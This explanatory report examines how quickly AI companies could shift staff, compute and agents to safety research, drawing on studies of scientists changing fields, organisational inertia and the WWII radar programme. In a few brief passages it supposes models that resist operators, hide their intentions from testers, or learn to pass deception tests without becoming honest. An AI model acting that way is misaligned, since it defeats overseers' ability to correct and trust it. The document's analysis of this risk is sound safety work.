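# How quickly AI companies could redirect their research to safety in an emergency

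## What would it mean to redirect an AI company to safety?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train the most capable AI models. They put most of their research effort into making models more capable and a smaller part into making them safe. Redirecting a company to safety means moving more of its existing people, computing power and attention to safety research. A company might do this in response to a serious accident, a model that resists its operators, or a sudden jump in what models can do. Nobody has seen a full redirection of this kind, so estimates of how fast it could happen are based on partial cases and analogies with other fields.

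One of those analogies came up in 2021 on the web forum LessWrong. *How do we prepare for final crunch time* took seriously the claim that most of the work of making AI safe will happen in the last few months or years before the most powerful systems arrive. The post called that period "final crunch time" and asked what people could do beforehand. One commenter expected help from outside the field, as when BioNTech went from working on cancer to developing a COVID-19 vaccine. The commenter suggested that people in neighbouring areas, including all the big tech companies, might join once the crisis came, and expected money to be available too.

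Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in a separate discussion under a March 2021 post by another researcher, Andrew Critch. Critch thought that trillion-dollar companies would try hard anyway to make their systems do what the companies want, so an extra researcher might do more good on other problems. Christiano replied that very few people were working on the problem yet, and that scaling up a field quickly is really difficult. He added that AI might progress too fast for anyone to solve the problem just in time without having learned about it in advance. He also doubted that companies would try hard enough, because customers may be quite happy with a system that only appears to do a good job.

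The two views do not quite contradict each other, since BioNTech is a single organisation and Christiano was talking about a whole field. They differ on how much of a model builder's skill carries over to safety, and the crunch-time post contains a reason for each answer. The post notes that safety research in 2021 was mostly abstract, partly because researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on. It says that they would have such systems later, and that the work would then look more like the tinkering engineers at AI companies do all day, which favours the BioNTech view. But the post also relays a worry that patching visible failures only moves the problems to where nobody can see them, so that researchers need a deep theory of what they are doing. If the worry is right, a thousand redirected engineers might mostly produce patches.

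### The kinds of work

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. For example, an alignment researcher might test whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer actually led to that answer. This matters because people who monitor models rely on reading that reasoning.

Safety work includes alignment research, but also security, monitoring, testing and protection against misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a typical example of this broader work. The company built an automated system to probe its own safeguards against biological-weapons misuse, then compared the results with those of outsiders it had offered rewards for finding weaknesses. Such work keeps bad users out, but provides little evidence about whether the model itself would behave well if it had more freedom.

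Capabilities research aims to make AI models more able, and much of it now concerns reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, which is one stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. For example, it might try to repair a faulty program and receive a reward if the repaired version passes its tests. People have to build these tasks, and in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found Anthropic recruiting for a team that does so. They also found OpenAI recruiting researchers to train models through self-play and simulators.

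All of this work runs on compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train, test and run models. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one specialised chip. The same chip can run a customer's chatbot in the morning and be used for reinforcement learning in the afternoon.

The line between capabilities research and other research is blurred. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is both easier to control and a better product, so a project to improve instruction-following could count as either capabilities or safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026) faced this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* when working out how outsiders could verify that a company had slowed down. They count as capabilities compute anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and they concede that they cannot define the line precisely. Their strict rule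 is meant to stop companies from hiding capabilities research under another name, but it would be too strict as a measure of alignment research because it would exclude useful projects. In an emergency, this ambiguity would let a manager who was ordered to move a department to safety comply on paper by relabelling its projects.

### What a company can move

A company has four things to move: people, compute, AI agents and the attention of its management. They move at very different speeds.

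Many employees of an AI company are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson found that in early March 2026, research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%. These figures describe open jobs rather than existing staff, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Still, total headcount is a poor guide to how many people could usefully start on alignment research next month. Some of the employees who aren't researchers could help with other safety work, especially security.

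Compute is quicker to redirect, at least physically, since an engineer can stop one job and start another on the same chips. It is also easier for outsiders to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

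That figure covers one week at one company, relies on the company's own classification, and counts only research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, includes Anthropic's caveat that the share does not measure the total effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training the strongest models. In an emergency, giving alignment researchers ten times as many chips will not produce ten times the results if they were not short of chips to begin with.

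Compute taken from capabilities research also doesn't automatically go to safety. Dean and Larsen give two example budgets, with invented numbers. In the first, which assumes no slowdown, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute and serving customers takes about a fifth. In the second, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%, so most of the freed compute goes to customers. A company could follow the second budget exactly, slow down a great deal, and do hardly any more alignment research than before.

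AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. They are the newest of the four, and their role is growing quickly. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reported. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how the work gets done, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Because a Claude model graded Claude's work, the exact percentage should be treated with caution, but there is little reason to doubt that the share rose.

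AI agents are the easiest workers to reassign in the sense that they need only new instructions, with no persuasion or new contract. But people have to check their work. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. If thousands of agents switched to alignment research overnight, there would quickly be too few people to judge their results.

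Management attention determines where the other three go, and it is the hardest to observe. A leader's public statement is weak evidence that anything has changed inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was studying Anthropic's internal data at the time. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it because of help from AI. This does not show that Amodei was insincere, since he was calling for a slowdown across the industry, and Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development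 inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated.

### When would a redirection count as a success?

Companies could do well on one measure of success and badly on another, so it helps to keep three apart.

The first is the time until work starts, measured from the decision to when people and agents are running alignment experiments that they would not otherwise have run. This leaves out the time it takes to decide. Another commenter on the crunch-time post pointed out that someone has to declare the emergency, and that unless people settle beforehand who decides and on what grounds, they could spend far too much of the available time arguing. A fair measurement would therefore start when the warning arrives rather than when the emergency is announced.

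The second is the time until useful results, meaning results that change how a company trains, restricts or releases a model, or that give it good reason not to release one. Anthropic's automated test of its misuse safeguards gives a rough idea of how long this can take. The company set the goal on 19 February 2026 and completed it on 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of its target. It already had a reward programme to compare against and a technical path in mind. An alignment problem with no known path would presumably take longer, but a company in an emergency could assign more people than Anthropic did in an ordinary year. Models would keep changing during the delay. If METR's estimate holds, they now progress about as much on well-specified tasks in six months as they used to in a year.

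The third is how long the change lasts. If a company moves 500 engineers to safety for three weeks, they will leave just as they begin to understand the problem. A training pause, a temporary stop to some or all training of a company's strongest models, is especially easy to mistake for lasting change. It frees compute and perhaps attention, but produces no alignment research by itself. Like any other measure, OpenAI's 2026 pauses should be judged by what people did with the time and what remained afterwards.

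### The starting point in 2026

How much a company would have to change depends on how much of its research already concerns safety, which outsiders can estimate only roughly. One way is to look at what companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016; 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021; and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. An AI model, Gemini-Flash-3, estimated from the titles alone how likely each item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety estimate to a yes or a no and fitted a trend for each company. The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, though the margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

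The fall at Anthropic was surprising, but it may not be real. A reader of Finke's study pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program never visited. The program missed posts on whether reasoning models use their scratchpad as people do and on a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI, among others. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version of the study.

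A more fundamental objection is that companies rarely publish the research that improves their strongest models, but publish more freely on safety and, in DeepMind's case, on the natural sciences. A share of publications therefore depends on both what a company works on and what it is willing to publish. For redirection, the share that matters is safety's part of the work on the strongest models. Most of that work is unpublished, so no second version based on public documents can answer this objection. Finke had also warned that the count gives a front-page announcement the same weight as one paper among hundreds.

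The other way is to count people. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 18 March, gave what it called a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a news-curation site, the estimate was that about 373 people work full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Neither Olson's method nor the definition of a safety job is public, and the definition might cover alignment research, misuse testing, content moderation or policy. The numbers also vary widely between companies, from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI.

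Definitions alone can change such numbers by a factor of ten. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* used a narrower definition and counted 620 technical safety researchers across companies, universities and nonprofits, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The two counts are some months apart, but growth is unlikely to explain a jump from 15 to 200 at a single company. The larger figure probably includes much of the wider safety work. The share of staff working on safety could also shrink even if no safety team loses anyone. Mentat notes that, days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its staff within the year.

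If the four companies moved a tenth of their employees to safety, about 1,100 people would join the current specialists. Even on the generous count of those specialists, each would have three newcomers to teach.

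## What does it cost researchers and organisations to change direction?

Most of the people an AI company moved to safety in an emergency would be new to the work. Nobody has good data on how such people perform, but economists have data on scientists who change subject, because scientists leave a public record of what they worked on and when. The main finding, called the pivot penalty, is that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have.

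### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues measured the penalty in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), using about 26 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2020 and more than a million US patents. To see how far a researcher had moved, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those the researcher had cited before. Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two sets of counts match in their proportions, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of journal citations.

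Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited a machine-learning journal 3 times, a statistics journal 4 times and a security journal never. A new paper cites the same journals 0, 4 and 3 times. Multiplying the paired counts and adding the results gives 3×0 + 4×4 + 0×3 = 16. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 5 for both. The cosine similarity is therefore 16 / (5×5) = 0.64, and the distance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A paper that cited only the security journal would have a distance of 1, the maximum. A paper that cited only the first two journals, 6 and 8 times, would have a distance of 0, because the measure depends only on the proportion of citations going to each journal.

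Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among recent papers, about 7% of those closest to their authors' earlier work reached that level, against about 2% of those furthest away. Patents showed a similar decline. The penalty for changing direction appeared in nearly every field, for both junior and senior researchers, and it had grown over the five decades studied.

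The usual explanation for why newcomers to a field do worse is that their expertise, reputation and professional contacts don't transfer well. If they do worse because they know less, an emergency team at an AI company will suffer too. The team has less to worry about if the reason is that reviewers and readers don't know the newcomers' names, since its colleagues will use a good result whoever found it. Citation counts don't separate the two effects.

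People may also change subject because their work is already going badly, so moving may not explain the whole penalty. Hill and colleagues checked this in two ways, one of which used retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, scientists who had built on it have a reason to leave the topic that has little to do with their own ability. Those scientists moved further than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their work fell.

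The other check was COVID-19, which drew in scientists from almost every field. Their papers on the pandemic were unusually far from their earlier work. On average these papers did better than others, presumably because so many people wanted to read about the subject, but those by scientists from the most distant fields did worse than those by scientists from nearby ones. The companies that made vaccines are a separate case, since a vaccine can succeed without anyone citing a paper.

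### The price of a new topic

The pivot penalty applies to scientists who did change direction. Most prefer not to, and Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to persuade them.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. It lets many scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls that set aside money for narrow topics. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes calls of roughly $2–3 million each, on topics including brain tumours in children and treatments for opioid abuse. Each call is close to some scientists' earlier work and far from that of others. By looking at who applies, an economist can work out how much extra money makes up for the extra distance. For example, if a scientist is equally likely to apply for $1 million on a familiar topic and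 $3 million on a less familiar one, the price of the extra distance is $2 million.

The full study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), applied this reasoning to about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one call. Scientists applied in about one case in 1,800, so the estimate depends on about 11,000 applications. An algorithm measured how similar the text of each call was to the scientist's earlier publications. A larger sum attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chances and makes money seem to have less influence than it does. Myers therefore estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, and held that number fixed when comparing calls.

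Myers found that moving a scientist one standard deviation further from earlier work takes about four times as much expected funding. One standard deviation is a smaller change than it may sound. The online appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a monkey trial of a vaccine against dengue, a related virus, and an average one would be a monkey trial of a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, the monkey counterpart of HIV. The scientist would need four times the expected funding to be as happy with the simian virus trial as with the dengue trial, even though both test vaccines in the same species.

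An earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of changing direction at an extra $1 million a year. In the 2019 article, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million for a 30% change in research, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Changes of that size are common in the data, but the money on offer explains little of which scientists make them. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times the effect on applications that being at the 80th percentile did.

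Part of this price may compensate scientists for working on a dull or difficult topic, rather than for switching topics. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls for areas where the agency had no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding some of those areas for good reasons. An AI company should expect the same problem if its engineers find alignment research vague or frustrating.

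Some other obstacles to changing direction would be smaller at an AI company. Myers points out that a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and a biologist who changes topic may need several new ones. An engineer who moves from capabilities research to alignment research can keep using the same chips and much of the same software. Companies can also assign people to projects, while the NIH can only invite them. Specialised knowledge and personal taste, which Myers also lists, would remain obstacles. An engineer whom a company orders to join a safety team may not have good ideas there, and can find another job if unhappy.

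Myers also looked at what happened after the money arrived. Winners probably had better proposals than losers, so Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. That is long enough for an emergency, but the fading suggests that scientists drift back to their earlier topics once the incentive ends.

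Myers also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than cover the extra cost to funders. But the calls were voluntary, so the scientists who answered them had judged that they had something to offer. A manager who moves a whole department loses that filter. Asking for volunteers first would keep some of it, but the team would be smaller.

### Changing discipline before a career begins

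Established scientists have a reputation and contacts to lose when they change field. New graduates have much less, so one might expect them to lose little by changing. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large US research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme.

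Their main measure of distance compares the words used in paper summaries from the two subjects. It runs from 0 for the same subject towards 1 for subjects with nothing in common. A move from computer hardware to theoretical computer science scores 0.07, one from physics to astronomy 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average applicant who changed subject moved 0.305.

After adjusting for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's university and other differences, Xiang and colleagues found that each full unit of distance lowered the chance of admission by 2.6 percentage points. The average move was 0.305 units, so it lowered the chance by about 0.8 points. The normal chance was 15%, so the relative fall was 5.3%, a small penalty about equal to the effect of a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grades on the four-point American scale.

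Having a referee from the new field seemed to remove most of the penalty. The penalty for an average move was about 1.1 percentage points among applicants without such a referee and about 0.3 points among those with one. This difference could have been due to chance on the main measure of distance, but it was statistically significant on two alternative measures. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

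The referee's contribution is less clear. Applicants usually get letters from people who have taught them or worked with them on a project. A letter may therefore matter because it shows earlier contact with the field, and that contact may be what helps. An AI company could test something similar by checking whether engineers who had already spent a few weeks with an alignment team did better after reassignment than those who had not. A safety researcher's recommendation would be a poor substitute for that experience.

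The students who enrolled after changing subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had made an average move was 10.7% less likely to graduate than one who had stayed in the same subject. Students who moved had similar numbers of publications and citations to those who stayed, and were no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited students of their year. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign of the pattern some people hope for, in which outsiders fail more often but occasionally see what insiders missed.

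These later results cover only students whom an admissions committee had chosen. If the committee was good at its job, it turned away the people who would have struggled most, and the true penalty is larger than the measured one. But people who change subject may also differ in ways that applications don't show, such as being more easily bored, which could make them slower to graduate wherever they studied. The paper does not claim that changing subject caused the delay. Its results fit the view that missing knowledge accounts for part of the pivot penalty, since these students had little reputation to lose.

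### When an organisation's strengths get in the way

A company can fail to change direction even when each of its researchers could. In *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*, Dorothy Leonard-Barton (1992) studied 20 development projects at five companies, including Ford and Hewlett-Packard, and argued that what a company does best also stops it from doing something else. Its strength consists of its employees' skills, its technical systems, its ways of managing people and its values. The values, which include beliefs about whose work matters most, are the hardest part to change.

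One of the cases was Hewlett-Packard's DeskJet printer. Marketing staff showed prototypes to people in shopping malls and returned with a list of suggested changes. The design engineers, who had more standing in the company, made only a few of them. The marketing staff then persuaded the engineers to go to the malls themselves. After hearing the same complaints there, the engineers made most of the other changes. They had discounted the feedback earlier because it came from marketing.

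The same could happen at an AI company where the most admired people are those who make models more capable. In a redirection, these people would have to take instruction from alignment researchers who may have had less influence the week before. The newcomers might respect the alignment researchers' judgement, or decide that alignment research had only lacked good engineers until now. This is probably a bigger problem at some companies than at others, and an outsider can't easily tell how big it is at any one of them.

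### What threat does to an organisation

Threat rigidity, a well-known theory in management research, predicts that an emergency will strengthen such habits. In 1981 Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all tend to react to a threat by taking in less information, concentrating control among fewer people and falling back on the responses they know best.

Rigidity could be harmless or even useful. A crew that has practised for a fire should quickly do what it practised. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues never thought rigidity was always bad, although later writers have mostly treated it that way. Rigidity is dangerous when nobody has practised for the threat. Unlike a stolen password, a model that hides its intentions from the people testing it would be such a threat.

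The evidence for threat rigidity is mixed in quality. Staw and colleagues built the theory from existing research, much of it on stress in individuals, and collected no new data, as Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* notes. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research that followed and found that many studies had used the theory loosely, and that it was still unclear which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions. It is better to treat threat rigidity as a common failure to watch for than as a law.

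Amabile and Conti (1999) surveyed employees of a large technology firm before, during and after it cut a large number of jobs. During the cuts, employees reported less creativity and less of the freedom and encouragement that support it. They reported a modest recovery later. Unlike those cuts, a redirection to safety need not threaten anyone's job, but engineers whose projects have just stopped may well wonder whether they still have a future at the company. If so, the company would be asking for very original work from people who felt less able to do it.

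Some organisations train against this. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, and from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and to question a captain who is making a mistake. Both counter the tendency for control to move upwards and information to become scarce, but they take practice, so a company would need to start before the emergency.

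### Money moves faster than habits

*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (Gilbert, 2005) distinguishes between failing to move resources, such as money and staff, and failing to change routines, the ways an organisation uses those resources. The older theory had treated the two as one. Gilbert studied American newspapers as the internet began to draw away their readers and advertisers. Once managers saw the internet as a threat, they spent heavily on it. But the same fear made them keep tighter control, experiment less and stick to what they knew, so many of their websites looked like the printed paper.

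An AI company could repeat this mistake. Its chips and job assignments are resources that frightened executives could move within days, but its main routine is to choose a measurable target and train a model until its score improves. If a model deceived its users, the company would follow this routine by building a test for deception and training the model until it passed. The model might have become honest, or it might only have learned what the test looks like. This is the worry about patches raised in the crunch-time discussion of 2021, and the example of Gilbert's newspapers suggests why a company might produce patches even with plenty of money and good intentions.

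Later research has made Gilbert's first finding less certain. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and co-authors repeated the study with German booksellers and European mobile-phone companies. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* reports that the prospect of a loss freed resources only when managers felt a medium amount of control over the situation. The prospect of a gain could also free resources, provided managers felt in control. For an AI company, this would mean that how much it redirects depends on how much control its executives feel they have, as well as on the size of the danger. Executives would have little reason to redirect anyone if they thought an ordinary software fix was enough, and might not bother if they thought nothing would help. A warning would free resources if it convinced them that the danger is serious and that alignment research has a fair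 chance of reducing it.

Gilbert's remedy for the second problem was a separate unit. *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, Gilbert's later study of one newspaper's move into digital publishing, suggests that people in a separate unit can treat the change as an opportunity while the parent company still sees it as a threat. Graf-Vlachy and colleagues also found that separate ventures gave people a sense of freedom and encouraged them to experiment.

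This remedy fits AI companies less well than newspapers. A news website can run without a printing press, but much alignment research needs access to the company's strongest models, its training data and the people who know how the last training run went. A unit with its own managers and its own standards for a good result might keep the benefits of separation if it had guaranteed access to all of these. If it had only an older model, it would be free to experiment but would be studying the wrong system.

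### How far this applies to AI companies

The pivot penalty depends on how far a researcher moves, and for many engineers alignment research looks close. On Xiang and colleagues' scale, capabilities and alignment research would probably both count as artificial intelligence, so a move between them would score 0. Hill's measure is finer, but researchers in both areas cite many of the same machine-learning conferences. The two areas also share methods. For example, an engineer who builds reinforcement learning tasks knows how models exploit badly designed ones, which helps in testing whether a model cheats. For this engineer, the COVID-19 papers by researchers from nearby fields are a closer precedent than those by researchers from distant fields.

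Both measures could also understate the distance, because they track what people read and the words they use, but not what they accept as proof. A capabilities engineer can usually run a benchmark to see whether a change worked, while an alignment researcher often has to judge whether a good score means anything. Someone can know all the software and still be bad at that. How quickly newcomers can learn this judgement, and how much of the specialists' time it takes, may matter more than any difference in vocabulary.

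Citations are a poor measure of how useful an emergency team is. A company may need somebody to repeat an experiment, repair a monitoring tool or show that a promising method fails, and such work gets few citations even when it prevents a disaster. Citations also take years to accumulate, while an emergency may last only weeks. None of these studies measured how useful people are in their first month on a new subject, which is what a company would most want to know.

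The penalty also compares research in a new field with research in the old one, but a company that has already decided to stop its capabilities research would lose the old work anyway. Suppose such a company moves 100 researchers, and take Hill's most extreme figures at face value. About 7 of them would have produced a high-impact paper in their old field, and about 2 would in a distant new one. That is a loss of 5 for science as a whole, but the company is choosing between 2 good alignment results and none. The move is worthwhile as long as the other 98 don't take up so much of the specialists' time that the specialists produce less.

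Self-selection is harder to correct for, because it could bias the results in either direction. If people tend to change subject when they are struggling, the studies make moving look worse than it is, and a company that reassigned its best engineers would do better than the averages. If people tend to move when they see a good opportunity, forced moves would go worse than the averages. The retraction results give some support to the second possibility, since those scientists were pushed to move and still did worse. That evidence is limited, though, because they had lost the basis of their earlier work and were not given a new team, a clear problem or a large supply of chips.

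The organisational research has a different weakness, which is that it consists mostly of case studies of newspapers, booksellers and manufacturers, whose managers feared for their sales. An AI company that discovers a dangerous model faces a threat from its own product, and more training, the response it knows best, may be part of the cause. The studies can't show how often companies in that position fall back on old routines. But they suggest checking, after a redirection, whether the reassigned engineers are still judged by how fast a score goes up, and whether anyone can stop a project because the score no longer means anything.

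## How did wartime research turn within months, and why was the turn back slower?

The Second World War is the best-known case of scientists changing subject quickly. When it began in Europe in September 1939, probably fewer than two dozen people in the United States worked full-time on pulse radar, which sends out bursts of radio waves and picks up the echoes from aircraft or ships. By 1945 nearly 5,000 people worked on radar under contracts from the government's National Defense Research Committee, and nearly a thousand university scientists formed the core of the effort. Both counts come from the committee's official 1946 report on its radar programme.

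Laboratories that governments had built for atomic research later ran short of work and took years to find a new purpose. In an emergency, an AI company would want to redirect its research as quickly as scientists did in 1940, but like those laboratories, it would be an established organisation with an established purpose.

### How the wartime research office worked

On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists start preparing for war. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee on 27 June, and it first met on 2 July, with eight members and no other staff. A year later it became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which added medicine and took projects further towards production. Together, the two bodies had about 18 months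 to get going before the United States entered the war. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reconstructs how the office worked.

Scientists and military officers set the priorities together. Ideas could come from the office's own specialists, the armed forces or an allied government. A specialist section then drew up a plan with a cost, a duration and possible contractors. The committee voted on the plan at a weekly meeting and Bush made the final decision, though he could also approve urgent requests on the spot. A project's main requirement was to help win the current war, which is why Bush preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets. This left little room for basic research. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the office's leaders, later wrote that the time for basic research is before a crisis.

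The office paid universities and firms to do the research instead of doing it itself. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities' staff and equipment, and it favoured those that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Each contract specified a problem and a date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. Contracts typically ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. The office could review a project within a week, and researchers almost always began work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before the contract was signed. By October 1941, 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists had been involved in the work.

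The government carried most of the financial risk, since it paid for research whether or not it produced a working device, and it covered overheads. Companies worried more about patents. Under the committee's first terms, the government alone decided who would own an invention, so a firm could lend its best engineers and then lose the right to use what they invented. Several firms refused to sign. After long negotiations, the committee let most companies patent their inventions and took a free licence for military use. It kept ownership where the government had paid for a whole new laboratory. An AI company can redirect its own staff without this kind of negotiation, but several companies pooling their safety results in an emergency would need one.

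The committee at first expected to show that a device was practical and then leave the rest to the military, but this didn't work well. The office later set up a unit to find manufacturers who could build enough copies for a field test. It also sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who tested new equipment without experts often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions.

*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) draws on the records of all 2,254 of the office's contracts, which went to 461 contractors and were worth over $9 billion in today's money. The budget rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third. Ten universities received more than 60% of the research money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23%. The office accepted this concentration for the sake of speed, though it knew that people would object.

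The effects lasted much longer than the office did. Gross and Sampat compared pairs of a county and a technology, such as electronics in the county that contains MIT. Pairs that received more wartime funding had followed the same trend before the war as those that received less. By 1970 the most heavily funded pairs were producing 40–50% more patents a year than those with no funding. The similar earlier trends support the view that the funding caused the growth, but they don't prove it, because the office did not choose its contractors at random. Some of the gap may also reflect inventors and firms moving between counties.

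This differs greatly from Myers's finding that the effects of targeted medical grants faded after four to five years. Scale is a likely reason, since the wartime money was enough to start local industries, and much of the later growth came from firms that had not done war work. A short emergency at one AI company would be more like the medical grants.

### The Radiation Laboratory

Microwaves are short radio waves, and the wartime programme used those of 10 centimetres or less. For an antenna of a given size, a shorter wave gives a narrower beam, which locates a target more precisely and can separate two nearby aircraft. Shorter waves also allow an antenna small enough to fit in a plane. In the summer of 1940 a few physicists and engineers tested microwave methods at the private laboratory of Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer and scientist who led the committee's microwave section. The results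 were discouraging because no available vacuum tube could produce strong enough pulses.

A British mission under Sir Henry Tizard solved this problem in the autumn. It brought the cavity magnetron, a tube that researchers at the University of Birmingham had developed, which gave short pulses of about 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Those pulses were about 500 times as powerful as the best American result of 1939 for an older kind of magnetron, which was 20 watts at a similar wavelength. The British also explained that they most needed a radar set for night fighters, which they had calculated could detect an enemy aircraft 3 or 4 miles away.

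The committee set up a laboratory at MIT and gave it a deliberately misleading name, the Radiation Laboratory. It ordered the main parts of the first radar set from industrial firms before the laboratory had any staff. Work began on 10 November 1940, months before MIT and the government finalised a contract. The initial staff of about 25, mostly university physicists, formed five groups, one for each component of the set. Nearly all the laboratory's early ideas about microwave radar came through E. G. Bowen, a member of the British mission who had long experience of radar and stayed for more than two years.

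The first experimental radar was ready by the end of December, about two months after work began. On 7 February 1941 a set designed for aircraft tracked a small plane more than two miles away, and by March the range was six miles. However, at the end of 1941 no microwave set was in combat use. In early 1942, with German submarines sinking ships along the Atlantic coast, the laboratory hurriedly converted parts meant for night fighters and installed them in ten patrol planes. The planes began finding and sinking submarines almost at once.

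Work therefore started within weeks, but useful results took more than a year. Quoting only the two months to the first working radar makes the case look faster than it was. Some of the original group had expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and then go home, but the laboratory stayed open for five years.

The laboratory had nearly 500 staff at the end of 1941, 1,700 a year later, 2,700 at the end of 1943 and eventually nearly 4,000. According to the National Defense Research Committee, many of the later recruits were young and inexperienced or had no technical training, and managing them took up much of the senior scientists' time. Manufacturing also took up their time. The laboratory had expected to hand over a rough model and let a company do the rest, but few companies could build the equipment. A car maker had to learn to make precision antenna mounts, and a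 lock maker learned to make the metal pipes that carry microwaves. The electronics company Philco took nine months to bring a laboratory set into full production, which the committee considered extraordinarily fast.

The physicists did well for newcomers, given the usual penalty for changing subject. They already knew the underlying science, and the magnetron had removed the main technical obstacle before they arrived. They also had help from Bowen, who came from a British programme that had begun in 1935 and employed 200 to 300 people in a single laboratory by September 1939. So the quick American start depended on years of work by people who had taken the threat seriously sooner.

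Radar also had a simple test, which was whether an aircraft at a known distance showed up on the screen. Newcomers could therefore see whether a change had helped without asking an expert. Some safety work can be checked in a similar way, such as finding security holes or speeding up a monitoring tool, but a good score on an honesty test is much weaker evidence that a change has helped.

The committee's report also credits the way the laboratory was run. It was a temporary organisation, so nobody was building a career there, and it had inherited no rules or rigid structure. Salaries did not depend on positions, so a scientist could take over a group, or give one up, without an argument about pay. The report was written just after the victory and includes an account by the laboratory's own leaders, who call it one great family, so some of its praise is harder to trust than its dates and staff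 numbers.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance, penicillin, that stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later a laboratory at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it but could not make enough to test on people. British drug companies were too busy with the war to help, so in 1941 Florey went to the United States. As with radar, the discovery already existed and the Americans had to make it usable.

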